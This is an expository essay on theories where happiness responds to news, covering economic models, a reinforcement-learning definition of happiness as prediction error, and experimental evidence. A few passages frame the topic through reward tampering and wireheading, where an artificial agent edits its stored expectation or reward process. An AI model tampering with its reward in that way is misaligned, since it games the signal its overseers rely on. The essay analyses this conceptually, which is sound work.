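# Can an agent gain by manipulating its own perception of news? Self-deception about good and bad news, and reward tampering

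## What does it mean for utility to depend on news?

Several theories in economics, psychology and computer science treat happiness as a reaction to news. On these theories, how an agent feels depends less on how well its life is going than on whether its life has just turned out better or worse than it expected. Such an agent can feel better by improving its prospects or by distorting the comparison, for instance by forgetting how much it had hoped for. In people, this distortion is a kind of self-deception. Machine learning researchers worry about something similar in programs that can tamper with their own reward signal.

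Kimball and Willis (2023) set out the economic version of the theory in *Utility and Happiness*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They first distinguish utility from happiness, which people conflate in ordinary speech. If a person chooses one option over another, the first has the higher utility for that person. Happiness is how a person feels, and psychologists measure it by asking people how happy they are right now, for example on a scale from one to seven.

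Much of the research on happiness assumes that these answers measure flow utility, the utility a person gets in a single period. Kimball and Willis think this assumption is wrong. Americans have far more of the things they choose than they did fifty years ago, yet their average happiness has barely moved (the Easterlin paradox). Happiness also drifts back towards its old level after a lasting change in circumstances (hedonic adaptation), whereas flow utility should stay changed. And people knowingly do things that lower their mood every day. People with longer commutes tend to be less happy, which the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer took as a sign that commuters misjudge what is good for them. Kimball and Willis answer that commuters may be giving up some happiness for something else they value, such as a better school for their children. The survey data are consistent with both explanations.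 Kimball and Willis argue that showing commuters are making a mistake would require evidence that they regret the choice, or would want to change it once they saw the happiness data.

### News, elation and baseline mood

The theory needs a way to add up a whole future. Lifetime utility is the agent's overall objective: the expected sum of flow utility from now on, with later periods discounted, as the agent's choices reveal it. If $U_t$ is flow utility in period $t$, $\beta$ is a discount factor and $E_t$ means "expected, given what the agent knows at time $t$", then lifetime utility $v_t$ satisfies

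$$v_t = U_t + \beta E_t v_{t+1}.$$

News is the difference between lifetime utility as the agent now estimates it and what the agent expected it to be one period earlier:

$$\text{news}_t = v_t - E_{t-1}v_t.$$

Suppose a person enters a draw for a prize worth 100 units of lifetime utility, with even odds of winning. Just before the draw, the person's expectation is 50. Winning raises it to 100, so the news is +50, while losing lowers it to 0, so the news is −50. A loser is now no worse off than a neighbour who never entered, but only the loser has had bad news.

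Kimball and Willis assume that the person has rational expectations, meaning beliefs that use all available information correctly. Future revisions of such beliefs average zero, as in the draw, where the news is equally likely to be +50 or −50. If the average were anything else, the person could have predicted it and would already have changed the expectation.

Happiness is then the sum of two parts:

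$$\text{happiness} = \text{baseline mood} + \text{elation}.$$

Elation is the part of happiness that depends on news from the current period and the last few periods, and it is negative when the news is bad. It fades because, as Kimball and Willis put it, "news doesn't stay news for very long." Baseline mood is everything else, including any part of happiness that someone could have predicted. Kimball and Willis provisionally list genes, sleep, exercise, time with friends, social rank and the pleasantness of the current activity as influences on it. They compare baseline mood to health, in that people want it and can spend time and money on it, but it is only one of the things they want, and they may not know how to produce it.

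In the basic version of this model only baseline mood enters flow utility. Elation works like a gauge. The winner of the draw wanted the prize, got it and felt elated, but the prospect of elation played no part in the decision to enter. Later in the paper Kimball and Willis drop this restriction and let people value the transient feeling too. In the simplest case they add a multiple of elation to flow utility:

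$$U^*_t = U_t + \theta \times \text{elation}_t,$$

where $\theta$ measures how much the person cares about elation. This is the precise sense in which an agent's utility can depend on news. There is a circularity in it, since elation depends on news about lifetime utility and lifetime utility now includes elation, and the authors have to solve for the two together. The figures in the prize example leave this feedback out and count only the value of the prize.

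With $\theta$ above zero, the agent has a reason to want good news over and above the events that the news is about.

### The same quantity in a learning machine

In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, a program acts in some environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most such programs keep a value estimate, a running estimate of their future reward, and correct it as they go. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked what happiness would be for an agent of this sort. They set aside whether the agent feels anything at all. Their answer is the prediction error, also called the temporal difference error:

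$$\text{happiness}_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V_t - \hat V_{t-1}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward just received, $\hat V_t$ is the new value estimate, $\hat V_{t-1}$ is the old one, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The agent is happy when the number is positive and unhappy when it is negative.

Daswani and Leike identify reward with pleasure and keep happiness separate from it. They do not define happiness as high reward because adding a constant to every reward would then change the agent's happiness, even though the best action would still be best by the same margin. In one of their examples, a volunteer in a drug trial has an injection every morning and feels a stronger pleasure each time. The pleasure is evidence that she is getting the harmful drug and not the placebo, so her prospects worsen as her rewards rise, and under Daswani and Leike's definition she is unhappy.

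The match with the economic definition is closer than the difference in vocabulary suggests. Substituting the formula for lifetime utility into the definition of news gives

$$\text{news}_t = U_t + \beta E_t v_{t+1} - E_{t-1} v_t,$$

which is the prediction error term by term, with flow utility in place of reward and expected lifetime utility in place of the value estimate. Even the purposes are alike. The prediction error is the number a learning agent uses to correct its value estimate. Kimball and Willis lean, with the warning that the idea is speculative, towards the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse's view that elation pushes people to work out what went right and dismay pushes them to work out what went wrong.

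The two accounts still differ. Daswani and Leike's definition includes no baseline mood, and they concede that it does not explain why some people are steadily happier than others. It also allows the value estimate to be wrong, because a learning agent bases its estimate on its experience so far, whereas the economic model in its basic form assumes rational expectations.

Daswani and Leike break the prediction error down in two ways. The first separates what has just arrived from what the agent has learned about later:

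$$\text{happiness}_t = \underbrace{r_t - E[r_t]}_{\text{payout}} + \gamma\,\underbrace{\left(\hat V_t - E[\hat V_t]\right)}_{\text{good news}}$$

where $E$ is the agent's own expectation just before the event. If the organiser of the draw hands the prize over on the spot, the winner's +50 is all payout. If a letter says that the prize will come next month, the +50 is all good news (ignoring the discount for waiting). The two parts can pull in opposite directions. Mary, in the authors' example, is on a budget flight and calm about flying when an attendant gives her a free drink. As she starts on it, the intercom announces that the engines have failed. The payout is slightly positive and the good news is hugely negative, so on balance Mary is unhappy.

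The other breakdown is by the cause of the surprise, and it applies to both payout and good news. Luck is the gap between the outcome and what someone who knew the true odds would have expected. Pessimism is the gap between that well-informed expectation and the agent's own. Suppose the person in the draw wrongly believes that the chance of winning is one in five, and so expects 20. A win brings news of +80, of which 50 is luck and 30 is pessimism. A loss brings news of −20, made up of −50 from luck and +30 from pessimism. Over many such draws, the luck averages out to zero and the 30 from pessimism remains. In a second version of Daswani and Leike's airline story, Mary was sure all along that the plane would crash, so the engine failure hardly changes what she expects, and she is pleased about the drink.

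They also prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment has an expected happiness of zero. This matches the rule that news averages zero under rational expectations. An agent can be happy on average only while its expectations are too low.

### Does human happiness follow news?

The main test comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They put 26 people in a brain scanner and gave each of them 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three choices they asked how happy the person was at that moment. They then fitted the equation

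$$\text{happiness}_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-j}RPE_j$$

to each person's answers. $CR_j$ is the certain sum if the person took it on trial $j$, $EV_j$ is the average payoff of the gamble if the person chose that, and $RPE_j$ is the prediction error, the gamble's outcome minus its average payoff. The forgetting factor $\lambda$ makes older trials count for less. The constant $w_0$ plays roughly the part of baseline mood, and a later paper on depression, *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, calls it exactly that.

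The equation accounted for 47% of the variance in a typical person's ratings. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound won just now. People started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end. A prize of £0 lowered happiness if the alternative had been to win £2 and raised it if the alternative had been to lose £2.

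The weights on $EV$ and $RPE$ matter more for the theory than the overall fit. The prediction error is the outcome minus the average payoff, so if the two weights were equal, the terms would add up to the outcome alone and expectations wouldn't matter. But in the weights that Daswani and Leike quote from the scanner study, the prediction error has 0.8 and the average payoff 0.35, so a gamble's outcome counts for 0.8 and the expectation for minus 0.45. A high expectation made people happier when they chose the gamble, but reduced their happiness by more than that when they saw the result.

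A follow-up with 21 people gives cleaner evidence on the first half of that sentence, because Rutledge and colleagues hid the results of about half the gambles. Choosing a gamble with a good average payoff still made people happier, even when they never learned the result. In the prize example, learning that you have been entered in the draw is itself news, worth +50 if you expected nothing.

Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the task into a smartphone game, where 18,420 unpaid players gave over 200,000 happiness ratings. The researchers split the data into 92 batches of 200 players. All three weights were positive in every batch, and the prediction error had a larger weight than the average payoff in all but one.

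Daswani and Leike reanalyzed the smartphone data using their own definition. They dropped 762 players whose ratings never changed, which left 17,658, and assumed that each player expected future trials to pay the average of the trials so far. The mean correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56, compared with 0.60 for the original study's equation and 0.59 for a model without expectations, in which happiness depends only on the discounted total of rewards received.

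That last number makes it hard to cite this study as proof that happiness is prediction error. Daswani and Leike call their analysis "inconclusive" because the average reward was close to zero (5.5 points, where a single trial could gain or lose up to 220), so the prediction error and the reward were nearly the same number. The smartphone game was not designed to tell the two apart. Counting losses more heavily than gains raised their model to 0.60, too little to settle the question. In fairness to their definition, they wrote it down before they looked at the data, whereas the three weights in the rival equation came from fitting human ratings.

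In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) independently repeated the original experiment with 50 people and a preregistered main analysis. The equation fit slightly better than in the original, explaining 54% of the variance. All the weights were positive, and the prediction error again had a larger weight than the average payoff (0.15 against 0.06). However, they could not reproduce the claim that this equation beats its competitors. It was the best of nine models for only 26% of the participants, and for 20%, the best was a model with rewards and no prediction errors. People may differ in how much expectations matter to their mood, but Vanhasbroeck and colleagues found no personality trait that predicted these differences.

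In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people chose repeatedly between two cars and had to learn which was more likely to win. The size of the reward varied independently of the chance of getting it. Happiness followed the surprise about the probability of winning but not the surprise about the amount of reward, although the players' choices did follow the latter. This counts against the simple formula in which happiness is the reward prediction error, but less strongly against the broader idea that happiness responds to news, because players could use a win, but not an unusually large prize, to learn which car to pick next. On that reading, mood depends much more on the part of the prediction error that helps players learn than on the part that reflects the payout, though one laboratory task is thin support for so general a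 claim.

All of these experiments use small gambles, and Vanhasbroeck and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real decisions, where there is often no certain option. The evidence from ordinary life is rougher but consistent with the experiments. Kimball and Willis cite a review which found that people who have advance notice of a spouse's death suffer a smaller and shorter drop in happiness after it. They also describe a pilot study in which American survey respondents were measurably less happy in the week after Hurricane Katrina but had almost recovered two weeks later.

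It seems fairly safe to say that expectations affect how people feel, but the exact formula and the idea that it is the same for everyone both seem uncertain.

### The question

News is the outcome minus the expectation, and an agent may be able to change how it perceives both. The person who expected 50 and won nothing could come to believe that they had only ever expected 20. Their disappointment would then shrink from −50 to −20, though they still would have no prize. They could also refuse to hear the result, or decide that the draw was rigged and the loss doesn't reflect on them.

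Artificial agents can do similar things. In reward tampering, an artificial agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Wireheading is raising a reward or pleasure signal directly, without the events it normally indicates. A program that rewards itself for beating a stored expectation, and can edit that expectation, seems to be in the position of the forgetful loser. The comparison needs care because an ordinary learning agent uses its prediction error only to correct its value estimate and does not try to make the error large. Daswani and Leike remark that an agent that tried to maximise its own happiness, in their sense, would no longer be a reinforcement learner.

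Can an agent that values elation raise its lifetime utility, and not just its mood for a short time, by changing how it receives, remembers or explains its news? If it can, how does this affect its decisions, and is a machine that does the same thing tampering with its reward?

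## Why does a rational agent with perfect memory gain nothing?

An agent that enjoys good news has a reason to arrange for more of it. Kimball and Willis prove that, under specific assumptions, the agent gains nothing on average by doing so. Their proofs rely on the fact that revisions of rational expectations average zero, as the prize draw illustrated.

### Why revisions average zero

Suppose the person in the draw is about to receive one of several possible messages about the result. By the law of total probability,

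$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_i P(\text{message}_i)\,P(\text{win} \mid \text{message}_i).$$

The left side is what the person believes now. The right side is the average of what the person might believe after the message, with each possible belief weighted by the chance of the message that leads to it. So the person cannot expect, on average, to become more confident of winning, whatever the messages are. Expected lifetime utility is also a probability-weighted average, so the same rule applies to it:

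$$E_{t-1}[\text{news}_t] = E_{t-1}[v_t] - E_{t-1}[v_t] = 0.$$

The same is true of news further in the future. Tomorrow the person will expect the following day's news to average zero, so the person already expects that today.

Good and bad news need not be equally common, however. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example equivalent to tossing a coin. A statistician starts out thinking it equally likely that the coin is fair and that its bias could be anything. Five heads in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis to 0.84. Another head, which has a probability of 0.80, would raise it by about 0.06, and a tail, which has a probability of 0.20, would lower it by about 0.24. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel exactly. An agent can therefore get good news most of the time, but its bad news will be correspondingly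 worse.

### Proposition 1: an agent that pursues happiness

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed measuring a person's welfare by adding up their momentary happiness over time. What would a person do who set out to maximise that sum? In Proposition 1, Kimball and Willis show that the person would make the same choices as someone maximising lifetime utility, given five assumptions:

- The person has rational expectations.
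- The person has perfect memory, including of what they used to expect.
- Happiness is the sum of baseline mood and elation.
- Baseline mood is outside the person's control.
- Elation is a weighted sum of present and recent news, and the weights are positive.

The last assumption means that

$$\text{elation}_t = a_0\,\text{news}_t + a_1\,\text{news}_{t-1} + \dots + a_n\,\text{news}_{t-n},$$

where the weight $a_0$ applies to news from this period, $a_1$ to news from the period before, and so on back $n$ periods.

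The person now adds up all the happiness they can expect from today on, discounting later periods. They cannot change what baseline mood contributes, so only elation matters to the choice. Past news still affects elation, because last week's disappointment takes time to fade. But that news has already happened, and the person correctly remembers what they had expected, so nothing they do today can change its effect. Future news will also elate or dismay them, but it averages zero, so it adds nothing to the expected sum.

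That leaves the news of the present period. Each unit of it produces $a_0$ units of elation now, $a_1$ units in the next period and so on, and the discounted total is

$$B = a_0 + \beta a_1 + \dots + \beta^n a_n.$$

(Someone with fewer than $n$ periods to live has a smaller $B$, since the feeling doesn't have time to run its course.) The expected sum of happiness is therefore

$$\text{constant} + B\,(v_t - E_{t-1}v_t).$$

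The agent also cannot change the old expectation $E_{t-1}v_t$, so a choice today can change only $v_t$. Since $B$ is positive, the option with the highest lifetime utility also gives the highest expected happiness.

For example, suppose a person can either enter the draw, which is worth 50 units of lifetime utility, or take a certain gift worth 40. Elation has a weight of 1 in the first period and 0.5 in the next, and there is no discounting, so $B$ is 1.5. If the offer is unexpected, entering the draw brings news of +50 and 75 units of elation, while taking the gift brings news of +40 and 60 units. The result of the draw will later add or subtract 75 units, which averages zero. Now suppose the person had expected the offer and planned to enter. They already expected 50, so entering brings no news, while switching to the gift brings news of −10 and −15 units of elation. Both elation totals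 are 75 lower than before, but the draw still leads by 15.

Even a person who cared only about feeling good now would choose the same way, because present elation depends on present news, which already reflects the whole future.

The assumption about mood is the hardest of the five to believe. People can sleep more or see more of their friends, and someone who did so purely to feel better might neglect other things they want more. The proof still holds if people have some control over their mood, as long as they cannot change its average level. Kimball and Willis use the proposition mainly to explain why people confuse happiness with utility. If mood seems to be beyond anyone's control, pursuing happiness looks the same as pursuing what you want. The assumption doesn't matter for the question of manipulating news, because the next result doesn't require it.

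### Proposition 2: an agent that also likes elation

Most people want many things besides happiness, and so does the agent from the previous section that adds $\theta$ times its elation to its flow utility $U_t$. According to Proposition 2, this extra term has no effect on the agent's preferences. Kimball and Willis state the proposition for an agent with rational expectations whose elation is a linear function of news, with positive weights that add up to less than one after multiplication by $\theta$. Their proof and their discussion of exceptions add three more conditions. The agent must remember its past expectations accurately. Elation must add to flow utility without making other things more or less enjoyable. And news about lifetime utility must count equally whatever caused it. The agent can control its baseline mood this time, because $U_t$ already includes it.

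The proof is easiest to follow when elation lasts for one period and equals the news. Let $v^*_t$ be lifetime utility with the value of elation included. Future elation again averages zero, so the only addition comes from the present:

$$v^*_t = v_t + \theta\,(v^*_t - E_{t-1}v^*_t).$$

The circularity is visible here, with $v^*_t$ on both sides. Solving for it gives

$$v^*_t = \frac{v_t - \theta\,E_{t-1}v^*_t}{1-\theta}.$$

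The old expectation is fixed and $1-\theta$ is positive, so the new lifetime utility is the old one multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. This cannot change which option is best, just as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit cannot change which day was hottest. When elation lasts longer, $\theta B$ replaces $\theta$ and past news adds another constant, but the argument is the same.

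Taking the average of both sides one period earlier gives $E_{t-1}v^*_t = E_{t-1}v_t$. Before the news arrives, in other words, valuing elation adds nothing to what the agent expects. Substituting this back,

$$v^*_t = v_t + \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,\text{news}_t.$$

With $\theta$ at 0.2, winning the prize is worth 112.5 instead of 100, and losing is worth −12.5 instead of 0. The draw is still worth 50, so an agent that likes elation is no keener to enter, even though the result matters more to it.

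The win now brings news of +62.5, of which the prize accounts for only 50. The other 12.5 arises because the agent values elation itself, so feeling elated is further good news, which produces a little more elation, and so on. The total is $50 \times (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + \dots) = 62.5$. Kimball and Willis liken this kind of feedback to the multiplier in Keynesian economics. The feedback is also why the weights must add up to less than one. If $\theta$ were 1 or more, each round of elation would be at least as large as the last, and the total would grow without limit.

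The weights $a_0, a_1, \dots$, which describe how quickly elation fades, do not affect the ranking of options. A person who values the thrill of a new house and wrongly believes it will last for years can therefore still choose the right house. David Schkade and Kahneman had argued that people who misjudge how fast they will adapt make worse decisions. Kimball and Willis reply that the mistake is harmless in this model, and that anyone who claims it does serious harm needs to show which assumption fails and by how much.

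### The friend who passes on only good news

Proposition 2 may seem to assume that the agent can't control how news arrives, and perhaps an agent with that control could do better. Kimball and Willis consider a person who asks a friend to pass on good news at once and to withhold bad news.

In the prize draw, suppose the friend learns the result first. The friend never mentions a loss, and manages to report a win only half the time. A report has a probability of one in four and raises the person's expectation from 50 to 100, so the news is +50. Otherwise the person hears nothing. Silence has a probability of three in four, made up of one in four for a win that the friend failed to report and one in two for a loss. After silence, the chance of a win is therefore one in three. The person's expectation falls to 33.3, which is news of −16.7. The average is

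$$\tfrac14 \times 50 - \tfrac34 \times 16.7 = 0.$$

Changing the friend's reliability does not help:

| Chance that the friend reports a win | Chance of a report | News from a report | Chance of silence | News from silence | Average news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | +50 | 95% | −2.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 25% | +50 | 75% | −16.7 | 0 |
| 90% | 45% | +50 | 55% | −40.9 | 0 |
| 100% | 50% | +50 | 50% | −50 | 0 |

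Silence means little if a friend rarely passes on good news, but if the friend always does, silence is as bad as being told of the loss. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more generally that if observing something would count in favour of a claim, failing to observe it must count against the claim. He concludes that no strategy for seeking evidence can raise a person's confidence in a claim on average.

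Kimball and Willis also consider a friend who asks, "I know what happened, do you want me to tell you or not?" The person hasn't heard the news yet when answering, so neither answer is better on average. If the friend would have announced a win without asking, being asked is already bad news.

The arrangement does affect how the news is spread out. In the second row of the table, the person usually feels mild disappointment, whereas an open announcement would have brought either delight or severe disappointment. An agent that satisfies Proposition 2 doesn't care about the spread. It may still prefer early news for practical reasons, for instance if losing means it has to start saving, but ordinary lifetime utility already includes the benefit of that better decision.

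### Successive changes cancel

After the friend's silence, the person will presumably learn the result some day. If it is a loss, the expectation falls from 33.3 to 0, so the two pieces of bad news are −16.7 and −33.3, or −50 in total. If it is a win, the expectation rises from 33.3 to 100, and the total is −16.7 + 66.7, or +50. Either total is the same as if the friend had told the person everything at the start, because changing the intermediate expectation makes one piece of news larger and the other smaller by the same amount.

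The same holds over a whole lifetime. Each period's news is $U_t + \beta E_t v_{t+1} - E_{t-1}v_t$. When these terms are discounted and added up, each later expectation appears once with a plus sign, when the agent forms it, and once with a minus sign, when the agent compares the next outcome with it. If $T$ is the last period, all that remains is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{T-t}\beta^j\,\text{news}_{t+j} = \sum_{j=0}^{T-t}\beta^j U_{t+j} \;-\; E_{t-1}v_t.$$

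The good and bad news an agent receives over its life adds up to how well its life went minus how well it expected life to go at the beginning, because the expectations in between cancel out. Designers of artificial agents rely on the same cancellation when they reward a program for progress towards a goal.

Kimball and Willis use roughly this result to criticise Kahneman's proposal. If researchers could remove baseline mood and add up people's elation from the age of 18, the total would measure how much better or worse their lives had turned out than they expected at 18. A country that gave its 18-year-olds much better prospects would score no higher on this measure, because they would already expect better lives.

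Unlike the two propositions, the equation holds even when expectations are irrational, as long as the agent compares each outcome with the expectation it really held and gives equal weight to every piece of news. A person who naively treats the friend's silence as no news feels +50 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, an average gain of 12.5. After silence they still expect 50, but the true chance of a win is only one in three, so they feel −16.7 on average when the result comes out. Because silence occurs three quarters of the time, this later disappointment cancels the 12.5 gain on average.

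### The same result for a learning agent

Daswani and Leike prove in a very similar way that an agent which knows its world has zero expected happiness. Their happiness has two parts, payout and good news, and each is the difference between what the agent finds and what it expected. An agent that knows its world expects the true average, so both differences average zero. If nothing in the world is random, the agent is never surprised, and its happiness is zero at every step.

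The theorem holds for every policy, meaning every rule the agent might use to choose its actions. This seems to conflict with Proposition 1, because if expected happiness is zero whatever the agent does, it is unclear how pursuing happiness could lead the agent to the best option.

Whether an agent can gain depends on the expectation it starts from. In Daswani and Leike's theorem, the value estimate is already based on the policy the agent will follow, so an agent with a poor policy expects poor results and is not disappointed when it gets them. In Proposition 1, the old expectation is fixed and the agent is still choosing, so a better choice brings better news. But a fully rational agent will have expected itself to choose well, so the best it can do is break even. For example, the person who planned to enter the draw got no news from entering and news of −10 from switching to the gift.

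Daswani and Leike also prove a counterpart to this for learning programs, such as those using the common method Q-learning, that estimate the value of the best possible behaviour while occasionally trying other actions on purpose. Once such a program has learned that value correctly, its expected happiness is zero or less while it behaves in any way other than the best one.

### Where a manipulation could get in

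Both propositions depend on the agent's future beliefs being rational, which an agent can have good reason to doubt. A disputed principle called Reflection requires a person's present confidence in a claim to equal the confidence they expect to have later. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that it binds only people who are certain that they will respond properly to true evidence. In one counterexample, from the philosopher David Christensen, you know that you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms, but you should not start believing it now. In another, from Frank Arntzenius, you are travelling to Shangri-la by one of two routes, and monks will ensure that you arrive with memories of the mountains whichever route you took. Even if you are on the mountain road now and can see the peaks, you know that you will later be only 50% sure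 you took it.

An agent that plans to deceive itself is in this position. Suppose that the person in the draw will take a pill tonight that convinces them they have won. Their expectation today is still 50, and they can be sure that tomorrow will feel like news of +50. Future news, as this person will feel it, no longer averages zero. (If they later discover that they lost, the fall will be 100, and the total comes back to −50.)

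Researchers can test whether ordinary people's beliefs are rational. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) does this using another consequence of the zero-average rule, which is that a rational person's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty shrinks. If beliefs move more than that, the person is not updating correctly. Researchers can detect this without knowing what the right beliefs would have been.

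Each of the remaining possible ways to gain requires breaking a particular assumption. Choosing when and how news arrives can help if elation, or the value the agent places on it, is not linear in news. This happens under loss aversion, which *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019) defines as a loss hurting more than an equal gain pleases. Timing can also help if elation does not simply add to flow utility, as in Kimball and Willis's example of a surprise party, where good news is worth more because friends are present. The agent must give up rational beliefs to gain by expecting less, and the naive person's experience with the silent friend suggests that this alone may not be enough. It must give up accurate memory to compare its outcome with a lower expectation than the one it actually held. An agent that takes credit for its wins and blames its losses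 on chance gains only if news about its own efforts carries more weight than other news.

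## Can an agent gain by choosing when and how its news arrives?

An agent with accurate beliefs can gain by choosing how it learns things if its feelings are not proportional to its news. Its feelings may then average above or below zero, even though its news still averages zero. If losing the draw feels twice as bad as winning feels good, hearing the result makes the person feel worse on average, and some ways of hearing it are worse than others.

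### When bad news hurts more than good news pleases

Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, model an agent of this kind, drawing in part on an early draft of Kimball and Willis's paper. The agent's flow utility in period $t$ is

$$u_t = m(c_t) + \sum_{\tau=t}^{T}\gamma_{t,\tau}\,n(F_{t,\tau}\mid F_{t-1,\tau}).$$

The first term, $m(c_t)$, is ordinary utility from what the agent consumes in that period. The rest is gain-loss utility, which corresponds to elation. It depends on how the agent's beliefs about consumption in each period $\tau$ have changed since the previous period, from $F_{t-1,\tau}$ to $F_{t,\tau}$. The weight $\gamma$ is 1 for present consumption and at most 1 for later consumption. A gain counts $\eta$ per unit and a loss counts $\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is greater than 1 because the agent is loss averse.

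News in this model is only about consumption, so the agent doesn't get elated about its own elation, and the multiplier from the last section doesn't apply.

Take the prize draw again, with $\eta = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ and all news weighted equally whenever it comes. If the person learns the result all at once, the average feeling is

$$\tfrac12(50) - \tfrac12(2\times 50) = -25.$$

Now suppose that someone first gives the person a hint that is right three times out of four. The hint moves the expectation to 75 or 25, and its average effect is $\tfrac12(25)-\tfrac12(2\times25) = -12.5$. The result comes later. After a good hint, its average effect is

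$$\tfrac34(25) - \tfrac14(2\times75) = -18.75,$$

and after a bad hint it is $\tfrac14(75)-\tfrac34(2\times25)$, which is also −18.75. The two steps together cost 31.25, so the hint has made things worse by 6.25.

The hint does harm because it sometimes moves the person's hopes in the wrong direction. A winner who first hears a bad hint suffers a loss of 25 that the later gain doesn't fully offset, since losses count double. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that merging two pieces of news always helps this kind of agent, as long as neither piece arrives later than it otherwise would.

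Hearing early can help too. People may feel news about next year's consumption less strongly than news about today's. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 for the prize while it is still some way off, learning the full result now lowers expected utility by 12.5 instead of 25. This is a real gain, because the prize is the same and the person believes nothing false. Even the hint can be worth having if $\gamma$ is low enough. At 0.4, the hint lowers expected utility by 5 and the later result lowers it by 18.75, for a total of 23.75, compared with 25 for waiting with no hint. But hearing everything now would lower it by only 10, and in this model no schedule is better than learning everything immediately. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that there was hardly any evidence on how distance in time affects the strength of news.

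One prediction of Kőszegi and Rabin's model is too strong, as they admit. If the agent hears its news in ever smaller pieces, and feels each piece in full, its utility falls without limit. Yet many investors check their shares every day. Kőszegi and Rabin think the expectation people compare news with probably adjusts more slowly than the model assumes. They also point out that someone who has just had bad news should welcome further small pieces of news. These pieces can make the loss a little larger or smaller but cannot turn it into a gain, so good and bad pieces count equally, and hearing them now leaves less to be disappointed about later.

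### Can the agent plan a pleasant surprise?

An agent that makes its own choices might also seem able to produce good news by planning to spend little and then spending a lot. Kőszegi and Rabin rule out the crude version of this by requiring plans to be credible, so a person who knows they will spend 60 cannot expect to spend 40. In every period, following the plan must be the agent's best option, given the expectations the plan has created. The agent picks the best plan that meets this condition, which Kőszegi and Rabin call a preferred personal equilibrium.

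The temptation still harms the agent. Suppose an agent has 100 to spend over two periods, and the best plan, judged in advance, is to spend 50 in each. In the first period, the agent considers spending one more unit. The ordinary utility of that unit is about the same in either period, so it cancels out. That leaves a pleasant surprise about the present, with weight $\eta$, and bad news about the next period, with weight $\gamma\eta\lambda$. The surprise outweighs the bad news if $\gamma$ is less than $1/\lambda$. If losses count double, this happens when news about the next period has less than half the weight of news about the present.

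The agent can see this coming, so an even split is not credible. The best credible plan satisfies

$$(1+\eta)\,m'(c_1) = (1+\gamma\eta\lambda)\,m'(c_2),$$

where $m'$ is the utility of one more unit. With $\gamma = 0.4$, $\eta = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ and logarithmic utility, the agent spends about 52.6 in the first period and 47.4 in the second. It expected to do exactly that, so it feels no surprise. It has paid for elation with a worse division of its money and hasn't received any elation. If it could have tied its hands beforehand, it would have.

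Uncertainty about wealth makes overspending worse. For values of $\gamma$ between $1/\lambda$ and 1, an agent that knows its wealth in advance keeps to the even split, because cutting the next period's spending would be a clear loss. If it learns its wealth only in the first period, and the possible levels of wealth are far enough apart, it already expects the next period's spending to vary. A cut then feels less like a loss, and the agent overspends however rich it turns out to be.

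Kimball and Willis's linear agent avoids all this because news about its lifetime utility counts the same whichever period it concerns. So moving money from next year to today gives it no net good news unless the move is worth making anyway.

### When large news has less effect per unit

An agent with loss aversion alone can only try to limit its losses from news. It can gain if it also has diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further unit of news, good or bad, adds less feeling than the one before.

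Kimball and Willis offer a toy model of where this pattern might come from. A person works through news at a fixed rate $k$ and feels elated or dismayed until the work is done. Each unit of bad news takes $\psi$ times as much work as a unit of good news (they chose the letter because it looks like a pitchfork). At ten units a day, and with $\psi = 2$, winning the draw brings five days of elation and losing it brings ten days of dismay. If the person discounts later feelings at a rate $\rho$, the present value of the feeling that follows good news of size $x$ is

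$$g(x) = \frac{k}{\rho}\left(1-e^{-\rho x/k}\right),$$

and for bad news of size $x$ it is

$$g(-x) = -\frac{k}{\rho}\left(1-e^{-\rho\psi x/k}\right).$$

The curve is steeper for losses than for gains. It flattens out in both directions because the last days of a long elation are further off and count for less. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a curve of this shape for gains and losses in prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risks.

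This person still wouldn't gain by splitting up a win, because two pieces of good news worth 25 each bring the same five days of elation in total, and a gap between them only postpones some of it. But Kimball and Willis suspect that discounting bends the curve too little to match what people do, and they mention a variant in which the work grows more slowly than the size of the news. In that variant, splitting good news in two does produce more elation.

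*Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news* (Duraj and He, 2024) works out what such an agent would want. Suppose that news of size $x$ produces a feeling of $10\sqrt{x}$, so that news of 100 feels like 100 but news of 25 feels like 50. The table compares four ways of hearing the result of the draw. In the third, if the result is a loss, a friend who knows it says so immediately two times out of three. Otherwise the friend keeps quiet until the announcement, so silence raises the person's expectation to 75. In the fourth, the friend does the same with wins, so silence lowers the expectation to 25.

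| How the news arrives | Average feeling: losses count double, no diminishing sensitivity | Average feeling: diminishing sensitivity only | Average feeling: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | −25.0 | 0 | −35.4 |
| Hint (75 or 25), then result | −31.3 | 0 | −54.6 |
| Gradual good news (75 or 0, then result) | −29.2 | +20.3 | −17.7 |
| Gradual bad news (25 or 100, then result) | −29.2 | −20.3 | −78.7 |

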